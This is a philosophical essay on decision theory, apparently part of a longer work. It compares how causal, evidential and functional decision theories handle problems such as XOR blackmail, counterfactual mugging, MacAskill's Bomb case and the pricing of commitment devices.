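Updating first can imitate FDT in Parfit's hitchhiker, because the traveller's response affects how likely he is to reach the city. It cannot do so in counterfactual mugging, where the probability of heads is one half whatever the agent would do and paying benefits the agent only in the cases where the coin lands tails. Once the agent has given those cases zero probability, they cannot affect its choice, even if the model includes an arrow from its response to the prediction.

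FDT is also harder to defend in counterfactual mugging, because the agent that pays $100 gets nothing for it and knows this when it pays. In contrast, an FDT agent that leaves $1,000 behind in Transparent Newcomb has a million dollars, and the traveller who pays the driver is alive.

### XOR blackmail

The honest predictor's letter about termites is a useful test in the other direction, because here the agent that ignores its observation keeps its money. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. They credit it to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, which draws a causal graph for a problem called Evidential Blackmail.

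If the predictor is never wrong, there are four possibilities:

| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay on receiving a letter | Letter; loses $1,000 | No letter; loses $1,000,000 |
| Agent would refuse on receiving a letter | No letter; loses nothing | Letter; loses $1,000,000 |

An agent that is willing to pay receives a letter and loses $1,000 when its house is sound. Its willingness to pay never prevents termites, so an FDT agent refuses to pay, as before.

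An EDT agent that has received the letter pays. Given the letter, paying would mean that there are no termites, and refusing would mean that there are. The agent therefore values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000. The tickle defence, which helped an EDT agent with the smoking lesion, does not help here. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the agent pays even if it knows its own desires perfectly and already knows that it will pay.

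A temporal CDT agent refuses because in its graph neither the letter nor the termites depend on its act. Structural CDT's graph has an arrow from the agent's response to the letter, because the predictor studied how the agent would respond. An arrow also runs from the termites to the letter, but none runs from the response to the termites. It might seem that the structural agent should refuse too.

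The difficulty is that the letter is a common effect of the agent's response and the termites. Conditioning on a common effect can make its causes informative about each other, even if they were independent before. Stern illustrates this with a woman who gets food poisoning after eating lunch and dinner at two restaurants with separate suppliers. If she learns that the lunch restaurant's food was fine, she should become more suspicious of her dinner.

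In the same way, when a structural CDT agent sets its response and then conditions on the letter, it concludes that it has no termites if the response is "pay" and that it has them if the response is "refuse". It therefore assigns the same values to the two responses as the EDT agent does, and it pays. It can't avoid this by leaving out the arrow to the letter, because that arrow is drawn for the same reason as the arrow to the prediction in Newcomb's problem.

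A structural CDT agent that updates on the letter before choosing refuses to pay. Suppose it initially gave termites a probability of one half and gave itself an even chance of paying. After it receives the letter, the probability of termites is still one half, and imagining a different response doesn't change this. Paying is therefore worth −$500,500 and refusing −$500,000, the same values as under FDT.

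The order of updating and intervening may also explain why MacDermott and colleagues say that updateful FDT and EDT intuitively disagree about XOR blackmail. EDT recommends paying, so updateful FDT would have to recommend refusing. But their formula for updateful FDT, E[U | do(D), Obs], normally means intervening first and then conditioning, and an agent that does this pays if its decision affects the letter. Their intuition fits an agent that updates first.

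The table compares the advice in all four problems. The entries for the agent that updates first hold if it initially considered the two responses equally likely.

| What the agent has seen | Temporal CDT | Structural CDT, intervening first | Structural CDT, updating first | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full box | Take both | Take both | Take one | Take one |
| The city | Refuse to pay | Refuse to pay | Pay | Pay |
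| Heads | Refuse to pay | Refuse to pay | Refuse to pay | Pay |
| The termite letter | Refuse to pay | Pay | Refuse to pay | Refuse to pay |

An agent that uses structural CDT and intervenes first follows the worse rule in every row, judged by expected payoff before the observation. The arrow to the prediction brings no benefit in the first three problems and costs the agent money in the fourth, where temporal CDT leads to the better rule. An agent that updates first does much better, but its choice depends on what it used to believe about itself, and it still never pays in counterfactual mugging.

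### Evidence about the outcome of a choice

Seeing a full box in Transparent Newcomb is ordinary evidence about the past in temporal CDT's graph, but in structural CDT's graph it is evidence about the outcome of the agent's choice, which makes the choice exotic in Stern's sense. Causal decision theorists already disagree about how to handle exotic choices that don't involve predictors.

In one of Stern's examples, you would enjoy smoking but hate to get cancer. An oracle tells you that smoking causes cancer, but only by blackening the lungs. It also shows you the result of a future medical test, which reveals that your lungs will blacken. Some versions of CDT, such as Howard Sobel's, give you a reason not to smoke, because your chance of cancer would be higher if you smoked. Others, such as David Lewis's, support smoking, roughly because the outcome is already settled.

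The two orders similarly give conflicting recommendations here. If you condition on the test result last, your lungs are black whether or not you smoke, so you may as well enjoy smoking. If you condition on it first, your model may still allow your lungs to be healthy if you abstain, which gives you a reason to do so.

Stern's own concern is interventionist versions of CDT. Ordinarily, an intervention gives the agent no evidence about anything that isn't downstream of the act. For example, if you don't yet know whether you will smoke, intervening to smoke is no evidence about your genes. But this independence can fail once the agent has evidence about an effect of its act, because that effect may have other causes. XOR blackmail has this form if we draw structural CDT's graph with the agent's response as a cause of the letter.

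Stern argues that his new way of updating on such evidence lets the interventionist keep the advice that causal reasoning supports. He adds that the procedure is principled only if interventionists replace their usual conception of choice with one he calls Ramseyan, which differs only when choice is exotic. A structural CDT agent might be able to use a similar procedure to resist the blackmailer. But it would have to do so far more often than other causal decision theorists, because on its graph any reliable prediction that it has seen makes its choice exotic.

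In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that knowing the consequences of a choice in advance creates no new problems for CDT. On this view, some of the supposed problems aren't problems, some are old problems in a new form, and others are problems for theories of subjunctive supposition, which are theories of what would be the case if something else were true. The question of whether to update or intervene first seems to belong to the last group. It concerns what an agent that can see a million dollars should suppose about the money when it imagines taking both boxes.

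A temporal CDT agent can therefore keep the rule "choose the act with the best effects" and look for a better theory of supposition. This defence is weaker for structural CDT, because the two theories use the same rule and differ only in their accounts of what would change with the act. If structural CDT doesn't specify whether something the agent has already seen can change, it gives no definite advice to an agent looking at a full box.

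## What each agent would pay to bind itself in advance

Suppose a seller offers an agent a device that will force it to perform a particular act later. If the agent can foresee how it will respond to a full box, it can calculate the most it should pay for the device, which is its expected payoff with the device minus its expected payoff without it.

This comparison assumes that the seller makes the offer before the prediction and that the agent correctly foresees what it would do without the device. The predictor can see whether the agent has bought the device and is right 99% of the time about both bound and unbound agents. The agent pays from its savings, whatever happens later. The structural CDT agent intervenes first and then conditions on what it has seen.

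### The price in each problem

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the device forces the agent to take one box. A temporal CDT agent would otherwise take both, so it would pay up to $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000 for it. A structural CDT agent takes one box anyway, so it would pay nothing.

In Transparent Newcomb, the device forces the agent to take one box if it sees the million, and leaves it free to take both if it doesn't. Without the device, both CDT agents would take both boxes whatever they saw, so each would pay up to $990,010 − $11,000 = $979,010 for it. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the device forces the traveller to pay on arrival, and the maximum price is $989,010 − $10,000, which is also $979,010.

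The table also includes counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail, with a predictor who is never wrong. In XOR blackmail, the agent initially assigns a probability of one half to the house having termites.

| Problem | Act the device forces | Temporal CDT | Structural CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | $979,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Transparent Newcomb | Take one box if it is full | $979,010 | $979,010 | $0 |
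| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pay on arrival | $979,010 | $979,010 | $0 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay on heads | $4,950 | $4,950 | $0 |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse to pay | $0 | $500 | $0 |

An FDT agent would pay nothing because it already ranks its responses by the beliefs it had before it looked, so the device could only force it to do what it would have done anyway. An EDT agent would pay the same as the structural agent in every row. The arrow to the prediction saves the structural agent $979,000 in the first problem, but once the agent can see the result, it needs the device as much as an agent without the arrow does.

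It is harder to say how much a structural agent that updates first would pay for the device, because its choice depends on what it expects itself to do. In Transparent Newcomb, the device is worth nothing to the agent if it is certain that it will take one box, and $979,010 if it is certain that it will take both.

These are the highest prices the agents would pay, and a seller who knows them can take nearly all the gain. On average, a temporal CDT agent that pays $978,999 for the device in Newcomb's problem is a dollar better off than it would be without the device.

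### Offers that come too late

A temporal CDT agent has to buy the device before the prediction, because afterwards being bound to one box would cost it $1,000 and gain it nothing. At that point it would pay up to $1,000 to have the device removed. The structural agent still values the device at zero in the ordinary problem, since it already plans to take one box.

The two agents differ more in Transparent Newcomb if the seller arrives after the prediction, while a cloth still covers the boxes. The temporal agent foresees that it would take both boxes, so it thinks there is a 1% chance that the million is there. If it is, the device would make the agent give up $1,000, so the agent values the device at −$10. If the predictor foresaw the offer and worked out how the structural agent would answer it, the graph has an arrow from the purchase to the prediction, and the structural agent should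 still pay up to $979,010. If she considered only what the agent would do without a device, buying one doesn't affect her prediction, and the structural agent also values it at −$10.

Once the cloth comes off and the million is visible, the device is worth −$1,000 to both agents. A temporal agent therefore has reason to bind itself only before the prediction, while a structural agent can have reason to do so until it looks.

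In some problems, an agent can't buy a binding device early enough for it to help. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) describes a Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. A temporal CDT agent can never influence this prediction, so even the power to bind itself at will doesn't help. A structural agent might take one box without any device, provided it can justify an arrow to a prediction made before it was born.

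Parfit's hitchhiker can also leave the structural agent without an opportunity to bind itself. Suppose the driver finds the traveller unconscious, reads his diary, and concludes that he would pay. The traveller learns of the arrangement only when he wakes up in the city, too late to buy a commitment device for this occasion. Under either form of CDT, he refuses to pay. Under FDT he pays, because the driver's judgement depended on the traveller's decision function even though he was unconscious.

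### Rewriting oneself

An agent that can rewrite its own program can bind itself without buying a commitment device. A temporal CDT agent with this ability would choose its new program by the program's physical effects from that moment on, so it would not turn itself into an FDT agent with no further use for such devices.

Suppose a CDT agent rewrites itself on Monday. One predictor studied it on Sunday, another will study it on Tuesday, and on Wednesday it will face a pair of boxes from each. The new program takes one box from the second predictor, for an expected $990,000, because the rewriting can affect Tuesday's prediction. It takes both boxes from the first because the rewriting can't affect Sunday's prediction, whereas an FDT agent takes only one box from each predictor.

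If somebody copied the agent on Sunday and both copies rewrite themselves on Monday, each copy's new program will also defect against its twin, because neither rewriting physically affects the other. Two FDT agents would cooperate. A copy might do better if its twin could inspect the new program before choosing, because the rewriting would then physically affect the twin's choice.

The agent also keeps what it knew on Monday. If it had already learned that a coin landed heads, it would not write a program that pays $100 for the sake of a reward it would have received on tails. It would write one that pays if a later toss lands heads, provided that the predictor will examine the new program. The new program therefore resembles updateless CDT, but only for predictions and observations made after it is written.

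A structural CDT agent that rewrote itself would act more like an FDT agent. Its new program would take one box from Sunday's predictor too, since its graph has an arrow to that prediction. It would also take one box in transparent problems where it hadn't yet looked. But if it had seen a full box on Sunday, it would still plan to take both on Wednesday. Its choice in the twin problem would still depend on which graph it draws.

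### Gauthier and McClennen

Well before FDT, philosophers were arguing about plans that an agent later has reason to abandon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes how a series of choices can serve someone badly even though each choice seems well suited to her concerns. One response, called sophisticated choice, is to predict what one will do later and choose now based on that prediction, as an agent does when it buys a binding device.

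David Gauthier proposed changing the rule for the later choice. Under his theory of constrained maximisation, someone who can make a mutually beneficial agreement in a prisoner's dilemma should keep it. The reason, as Darwall (2022) summarises it, is that people who always maximise their own utility are likely to do worse by that standard, because others will often make agreements only with people who keep them. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, divides the argument into two steps. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to cooperate with others who have it, because having it is beneficial. Second, it is then rational to act on that disposition.

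Parfit (2001) remarked that it would be even better to appear trustworthy while breaking promises whenever that was to one's advantage. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent for this, meaning that they can't always conceal their intentions. In Parfit's hitchhiker, very little translucency is enough to make paying the better rule. If the driver predicts correctly with probability a, the rule of paying is worth $999,000 × a and the rule of refusing is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − a), so paying is better whenever a is above about 50.03%.

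Gauthier's second step is more controversial. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, rejects Gauthier's argument that if it is rational to intend to drink the toxin, it is also rational to drink it. Structural CDT likewise allows that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but not to act on it. Its agent would pay for a disposition to reward the driver, then judge that it should not reward him.

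Constrained maximisation therefore gives the same answer as FDT about the traveller who has promised to pay. It gives less direct guidance about Newcomb's problem, where the agent and the predictor have agreed on nothing. Its first step also requires that the agent benefit from acquiring the disposition. If only ordinary causal effects count as benefits, acquiring it after the prediction brings none. Gauthier's agent is then much like a CDT agent that has rewritten itself, except that Gauthier also claims its later acts are rational.

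Edward McClennen's rule, resolute choice, is to adopt the best plan and then carry it out, even if one would choose differently without the plan. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen 2009) discusses it alongside Gauthier's theory. McClennen argues that coordinating its choices with its plan benefits the agent both when it plans and when it acts. This defence works well for the traveller, who is alive when he has to pay and still has most of what the rescue was worth. It works badly for an agent that has just seen the mugger's coin land heads, because paying then only loses it $100.

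Resolute choice gives the same verdict as FDT when the agent had a chance to plan. The unconscious traveller had no such chance, so he has no plan to carry out. Schwarz argues in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* that an agent controls only what it does at the present choice point, so what would happen if it chose differently at other times is irrelevant to what it should do now. A causal decision theorist could use this argument even against a traveller who did plan.

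Meacham distinguishes two senses of binding. In the first, the agent has an extra option that leads straight to the outcome of a plan. In the second, it has the willpower to carry out whatever it plans. Willpower doesn't help an agent that follows a standard decision theory such as CDT at every step, because it can't carry out a plan that violates the theory. The prices in the table are therefore for binding in the first sense.

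### An apple in infinitely many pieces

An agent can need to bind itself even if nobody predicts what it will do. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives the example of Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes in a finite time. She can take any finite number of pieces without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden.

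In Meacham's version, the first piece is worth 1/2 to Eve, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking the one in front of her. If she believes that taking it won't influence her later choices, CDT requires her to take it. The same is true of every piece, so she takes them all, is expelled, and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to take exactly the first ten pieces, she would get 1 − 1/1,024, or about 0.999. She should therefore be willing to pay almost 10 to do so.

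Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve is rational at each step and is expelled anyway. They reject the suggestion that her choices are irrational as a series, because decision-makers only face individual decisions. In their view, she lacks the ability to bind herself, which isn't a failure of rationality. They therefore agree with CDT and disagree with FDT's claim that an agent should act as though it were already bound.

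Structural CDT's recommendation is less clear. Arntzenius and colleagues also consider a case with a separate adviser for each piece, all choosing at once. An adviser who thinks the others are like him could take his own refusal as evidence that they refuse too. Arntzenius and colleagues, as causal decision theorists, give this evidence no weight. A structural CDT adviser would have to decide whether his graph has an arrow to the other advisers' choices, the same question that arose in the twin case.

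Eve also loses her place in the Garden under some versions of FDT. If she chooses a complete policy, she can settle on "take the first million pieces", although a larger finite number would always be slightly better. But the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares published sets the output for one input at a time. If she holds the outputs for the other pieces fixed, she takes every piece and would have paid for a binding device. So an FDT agent sometimes has to choose a complete policy for binding to be worth nothing to it.

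### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Meacham draws the Binding Principle from this defence of CDT: a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. This principle would help structural CDT more than temporal CDT. Every loss the structural agent would pay to avoid disappears if the agent can bind itself before it looks, but the temporal agent still loses when the prediction was made before it existed. Meacham uses the same case to show that the principle favours EDT over CDT.

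He then rejects the principle, because adding a binding device to a problem makes it a different problem. He compares the defence with an earlier one, which held that CDT's instability in Death in Damascus doesn't matter because a man who could randomise would avoid it. The ability to randomise would be useful, but so would omniscience, and we still expect a decision theory to advise people who aren't omniscient.

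Binding would also help in a longer version of the Damascus problem, which Meacham takes from Reed Richter. The man starts halfway between the cities and chooses his direction one step at a time. Under temporal CDT, a few steps towards Aleppo make him more confident that Death is there, so he turns back, then reverses again for the same reason. He wanders for four hours, until he has barely enough time to reach a city before nightfall. He would pay to bind himself to either one. A structural agent expects Death to be in whichever city it chooses, so it has no reason to turn round.

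Meacham grants that a theory can't be blamed for a disaster that no theory could avoid without binding. To show that these disasters are avoidable, he constructs one that avoids them, cohesive decision theory. It evaluates comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem:

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

CS is the strategy, w is a possible world, iu(w) is the agent's initial utility for w, and ic(w : CS) is the initial probability of w on the supposition that the agent follows the strategy. The agent should perform the act that the best strategy assigns to its present situation. This is the act it would have bound itself to perform, but it doesn't need a prior plan or special willpower to perform it. The unconscious traveller can therefore follow cohesive decision theory, although he can't follow resolute choice.

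Like FDT, cohesive decision theory uses the beliefs an agent had before its observations. It does not specify how to suppose that the agent follows a strategy, so it has both causal and evidential versions. An agent following a version that used temporal CDT's graph would still take both boxes if the prediction was made before the agent existed. An agent following a version that used structural CDT's graph would pay nothing for any device in the table.

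The theory must also specify which beliefs count as initial. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first beliefs the agent ever had, and prefers the beliefs it ought to have with no evidence. FDT faces a similar question about the distribution P in its formula. If an agent came into existence already knowing that the box was full, going back to its first beliefs would not remove that knowledge.

### Commitment without a device

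Topper (2020) argues in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that an FDT agent gets the benefits of commitment without paying for them. A CDT agent has to pay a penalty to remove bad options because it can't rely on itself to ignore them, which seems odd for a rational agent. In Parfit's hitchhiker, an FDT agent pays the driver on reaching the city even though nothing binds it to. If the driver can read its reasoning accurately, that reasoning works like a public promise, so the agent doesn't need to make one beforehand.

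The FDT agent still pays the driver $1,000, as a bound agent does, but it saves the price of the binding device. If devices were free and always available in time, a CDT agent could do equally well in Parfit's hitchhiker. Topper's argument is therefore strongest where binding is expensive or impossible, and he says that binding must have some cost in realistic cases.

The saving also depends on how well other people can read the agent, as Topper acknowledges. In his version of Parfit's hitchhiker, death in the desert is worth −$1,000,000 and the driver predicts correctly only 70% of the time whether the agent will pay. An FDT agent that would pay expects 0.7 × (−$1,000) + 0.3 × (−$1,000,000) = −$300,700, because the driver has a 30% chance of wrongly predicting that it won't. If it could sign an enforceable contract that removed all doubt, it would be certain of rescue and lose only $1,000,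 so it should pay up to $299,700 for the contract. A CDT agent, which expects −$700,000 without the contract, should pay up to $699,000.

The prices in the table didn't include this benefit, because the predictor was no better at predicting bound agents than unbound ones. With a driver who is right 99% of the time, the contract would still be worth $9,990 to the FDT agent. It would be worthless only if the driver never misjudged anyone.

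## Whether an agent should keep a commitment it never made

An FDT agent has no use for most binding devices because it already acts as though it had bought them. If somebody offers the traveller in the desert an enforceable contract to pay the driver, he should clearly sign it. Whether he should pay when he has signed nothing depends on three claims, which can't all be true:

1. It can be rational to bind oneself to an act that one will later know to be the worse option.
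2. If it would have been rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to perform that act when the time comes, bound or not.
3. An agent that is certain what each of its options would bring should choose the option with the best outcome.

The first claim implies that the traveller should sign. The second implies that he should pay even if he never had the chance to sign. The third implies that he should keep his money, because he is already in the city and knows that paying will cost him $1,000 and gain him nothing. Almost everyone accepts the first claim, but defenders of FDT reject the third and causal decision theorists reject the second.

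### The bomb in the left box

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) calls the third claim Guaranteed Payoffs and thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy it. His Bomb example is meant to show what rejecting it involves. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a live bomb, and an agent that takes it will burn slowly to death.

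A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction, so it can't gain a useful reputation by its choice.

FDT recommends taking Left. Suppose burning to death is as bad for the agent as losing $1 billion. If its response to the bomb is to take Right, the predictor almost certainly foresaw this, and the agent pays $100. If its response is to take Left, there is a bomb only if the predictor made a mistake, so the expected loss is $1 billion × 10⁻²⁴, a tiny fraction of a cent. Left is the better response unless the agent would give up more than $10²⁶ to avoid the fire. If no sum would be enough, FDT would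 recommend Right, but a person who reasoned like that could never cross a road to save $100, because crossing carries a small risk of death.

MacAskill considers this advice much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT. The agent knows there is a bomb in the box and that paying $100 would save its life. MacAskill expects the objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything, and replies that a similar principle for near certainty would work just as well.

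The case must specify what the simulated agent saw, as a comment published with the essay points out. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, the predictor learned only how the agent responds to an empty box. The agent's response to a bomb had no effect on the prediction, so FDT recommends Right. FDT recommends Left only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too.

In that case, the agent might wonder whether it is the simulation. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), an essay critical of FDT, reports that many of FDT's defenders use this idea in Newcomb's problem. If the idea worked in Bomb, even a causal decision theorist could take Left, because a simulated choice affects what the predictor does next.

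Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, and cares about the real agent either way. Taking Left saves the real agent $100 if the agent choosing is the simulation and kills the real agent otherwise, so on average Left is worse by about $500 million. But an agent already sure that it will take Left should think it is almost certainly the simulation, because real agents that take Left hardly ever see a bomb, and so Left is better for it. The idea that the agent may be the simulation therefore supports whichever box the agent already expects to take. It also conflicts with the stipulation that the agent knows its situation.

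### Why structural CDT takes the right box

Temporal CDT and EDT agents condition on the bomb and take Right. A structural CDT agent that intervenes before conditioning also takes Right, even though its graph has the same arrow from its response to the prediction as in Newcomb's problem. Setting its response to Left makes a bomb extremely unlikely, but conditioning on the bomb then leaves only the cases where the predictor was wrong, and the agent burns to death in all of them. Setting its response to Right costs it $100.

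This agent can take one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem without violating Guaranteed Payoffs, because the principle doesn't apply when the agent doesn't know what the opaque box contains. Once an observation settles everything that matters apart from the act, conditioning on it rules out every other possibility, whichever arrows the graph contains. An agent that intervenes first and then conditions therefore always satisfies the principle. The drawback is that, before the prediction, it would have paid almost $100 to bind itself with a device that forced it to take Left.

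MacAskill's objection also applies to a structural CDT agent that updates on what it sees before choosing. Suppose the agent initially thought it was equally likely to respond to a bomb with Left or Right. Seeing the bomb makes it almost certain that it was disposed to take Right, while the probability that the predictor made a mistake stays at one in a trillion trillion. When the agent then sets its response to Left, its model recalculates the prediction and no longer contains a bomb, so the agent takes Left.

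Oddly, an agent that was earlier certain what it would do also ends up doing the opposite. If it was certain it would take Right, it infers that the predictor made no mistake, concludes that Left would have been safe if it had been going to take Left, and so takes Left. If it was certain it would take Left, it infers that the predictor did make a mistake, and takes Right. In Transparent Newcomb, by contrast, agents did what they had been certain they would do.

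### Schwarz's blackmailer and dog walker

Schwarz makes a similar objection with a more ordinary threat. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but she can make mistakes, and you are certain that you will never be in this situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. FDT can recommend refusing, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed, but Schwarz doesn't see how that matters to someone already being blackmailed.

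Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of advice in a problem they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent sends her $1,000. She runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she mistakes 0.09% of the agents that would refuse for agents that would pay. An agent that would pay always loses $1,000, while one that would refuse loses $900 on average (0.0009 × $1,000,000). An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after it receives the blackmail letter and knows that she has misjudged it. If her error rate were above 0.1%, it would pay.

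By the same calculation, if ruin costs $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses Schwarz's demand for $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from fewer than one in a million refusers. A commenter on Schwarz's post complained that FDT does pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Schwarz agreed that this depends on how fallible the blackmailer is, but pointed out that his objection requires only one case in which she is reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing.

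In the comments, he and another reader worked out a case that involves no threat and only a small amount of money. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog. On Friday, she asks for $9 back, though she can't make him pay. She convinces him that before she paid him, she had worked out that he should return the $9 according to FDT. This amused her so much that she gave him $20. Otherwise she would have given him $10.

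If Fred follows FDT, he hands over the $9 because that leaves him with $11, whereas he would have received $10 if FDT advised keeping the money. Yet he has the $20 in his wallet, and he earned it. The case has the same structure as Transparent Newcomb. The reader who suggested the case thought that the large prize in Newcomb's problem makes one-boxing look sensible because we associate taking both boxes with greed.

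Schwarz's third case, Procreation, is harder to assess. A man is deciding whether to have children, and he knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Schwarz concludes that under FDT he should have children. A causal decision theorist in his position takes his own existence as given, has no children, and is happier.

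One reply is that the father can't have faced the same choice unless his own existence also depended on such a choice, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz answers that the son only needs some reason to believe his father faced the same choice. But FDT's recommendation also depends on whether both men gave the decision function the same input. If the father knew different things about his own parents, the son could decide differently without changing what his father did. The description of Procreation doesn't specify whether the inputs were the same, so the case is weaker evidence against FDT than the blackmail case.

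Schwarz also objects to the way FDT evaluates refusing. The good consequences of refusing come almost entirely from cases in which no blackmailer appears, so there is nothing to refuse. In ordinary English, "if I refused" describes a situation in which I refuse. He suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares should say they are evaluating the supposition that FDT recommends refusing, which is different from supposing that the agent refuses. They could accept this without changing any of FDT's recommendations, but they would then find it harder to present FDT as simply a better account of what would happen if the agent acted differently.

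He thinks people who want agents to resist blackmail should change what the agents care about. A proud man who would rather ruin himself than give in to a blackmailer will refuse to pay even if he follows CDT, and blackmailers will avoid him. A prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own will cooperate. These are good explanations of why people behave as they do, but they don't answer the question about an agent that cares only about its own losses.

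Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict on blackmail from premises the other accepts. His examples and MacAskill's show how much someone has to accept to reject the third claim, but they don't show that the claim is true.

### How an agent comes to face the bomb

An agent that would take Left almost never sees the bomb. The Bomb problem needs an error rate because such an agent would never see the bomb if the predictor were infallible. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, defends FDT's advice on this basis, though he prefers to discuss updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT that ranks complete policies by the agent's prior beliefs. He says that taking Left is optimal according to the same probabilities that define the problem.

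His general principle is that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do across that whole process. If a trillion trillion agents that would take Left go through Bomb, on average one finds a bomb and burns, and the rest pay nothing. If the same number of agents would take Right, nearly all of them lose $100.

MacAskill objects that prior beliefs are a poor guide once we know more. Someone who thought she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tried both and preferred hummus, should choose hummus. Evaluating the choice by her prior seems to favour avocado. Demski replies that a policy can respond to what she learns. Even by her prior, "choose whichever I turn out to prefer" is better than "choose avocado whatever happens". Ranking policies by prior beliefs and updating on new evidence give different advice only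 in special cases, such as Transparent Newcomb and Bomb.

The reply shows that updateless agents can learn from experience, but it doesn't settle what to do about the bomb. A defender of FDT might compare the unlucky agent to a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost, but the agent can still take Right, while the gambler can't get her stake back. Both sides agree about how rarely this happens but disagree about whether the agent, once it knows the result, should still act on the probabilities that governed how it got into its situation. The third claim implies that it shouldn't, so appealing to those probabilities can't refute the claim without a further argument.

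### Regretting a choice in advance

One argument for keeping such a commitment is that an agent that conditions on its observations can foresee choices it already wishes it wouldn't make. On Monday, a structural CDT agent that will face Transparent Newcomb wants to leave the $1,000 behind if it sees a full box. On Wednesday, it sees a full box and takes both boxes. Its desires haven't changed, and nothing has happened that it hadn't already considered on Monday. FDT agents don't have this conflict, since they rank their responses the same way on both days.

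A causal decision theorist can reply that the agent's position has changed. On Monday, its plan could still affect whether the million would be there, but by Wednesday it can't. People often have good reason to abandon a plan when they learn more. However, they usually expect to benefit from being free to change their plans, and this agent expects to lose from that freedom.

Yudkowsky and Soares turn this into an argument about information. According to a common view in economics, a fully rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. But an EDT agent facing Transparent Newcomb would pay for a blindfold, because without one it would see the full box and take both. A structural CDT agent that intervenes first also does better not to look. If the predictor takes the blindfold into account, the blindfold is worth up to $979,000 to either agent, and nothing to a temporal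 CDT agent. Structural CDT therefore faces an objection in this problem that temporal CDT avoids, because it includes the arrow to the prediction.

The economic view that information never hurts a rational agent has familiar exceptions when other people respond to what somebody knows. A hostage may be glad of a blindfold because her kidnappers will release her only if she can't identify them, and nobody concludes that she is irrational. A defender of FDT can answer that her danger comes from the kidnappers' fear of what she might tell the police, and that she might be safe if they could be certain of her silence. Similarly, the agent facing the boxes loses only because the predictor foresees that it would use the information to take both. An agent that follows FDT doesn't need to avoid the information, because it would use it differently. That is an advantage, but a causal decision theorist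 will say it is the advantage of being bound by a commitment.

The next argument is that a correct decision theory should endorse its own use. A CDT agent that expects to meet predictors would change how it makes decisions as soon as it could. Yudkowsky and Soares give CDT credit for letting an agent recognise the theory's flaws, but they think a theory that advises agents to stop following it is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice.

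A theory isn't correct just because it recommends its own use. In a different context, Yudkowsky and Soares mention a rule that always picks the act that comes first alphabetically. An agent that follows this rule and has to choose between "keep my rule" and "replace my rule" will keep it.

The published version of FDT also fails the test in some cases. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* argues that an agent that knew it would play certain games would adopt updateless decision theory rather than the published FDT. The two copies in numbered rooms seem to be an example. Before it was copied, the agent would have paid up to $50 to become one that chooses complete policies, because that would raise its expected winnings from $50 to $100. According to an update to the post, the criticism may not apply to the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer.

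FDT does not endorse itself in every problem. If a mind reader gives a million dollars to everyone she predicts will follow EDT, an FDT agent that hears about this in time has reason to become an EDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim that FDT endorses itself to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what agents do in the problem itself. A causal decision theorist can respond that if this exception is acceptable, others may be too.

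### Making oneself irrational

Derek Parfit gave a well-known example of how it can be rational to make oneself irrational. An armed robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to kill his children if he doesn't. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short time, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug is rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational, even though he has good reason to be glad to be in that state.

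Many causal decision theorists, including Allan Gibbard, William Harper and James Joyce, take the same view of one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Joyce and Simon Burgess accept the resulting inconsistency over time. On their view, it is rational to bind oneself to one-boxing on Monday, but if one hasn't done so, it is rational to take both boxes on Wednesday.

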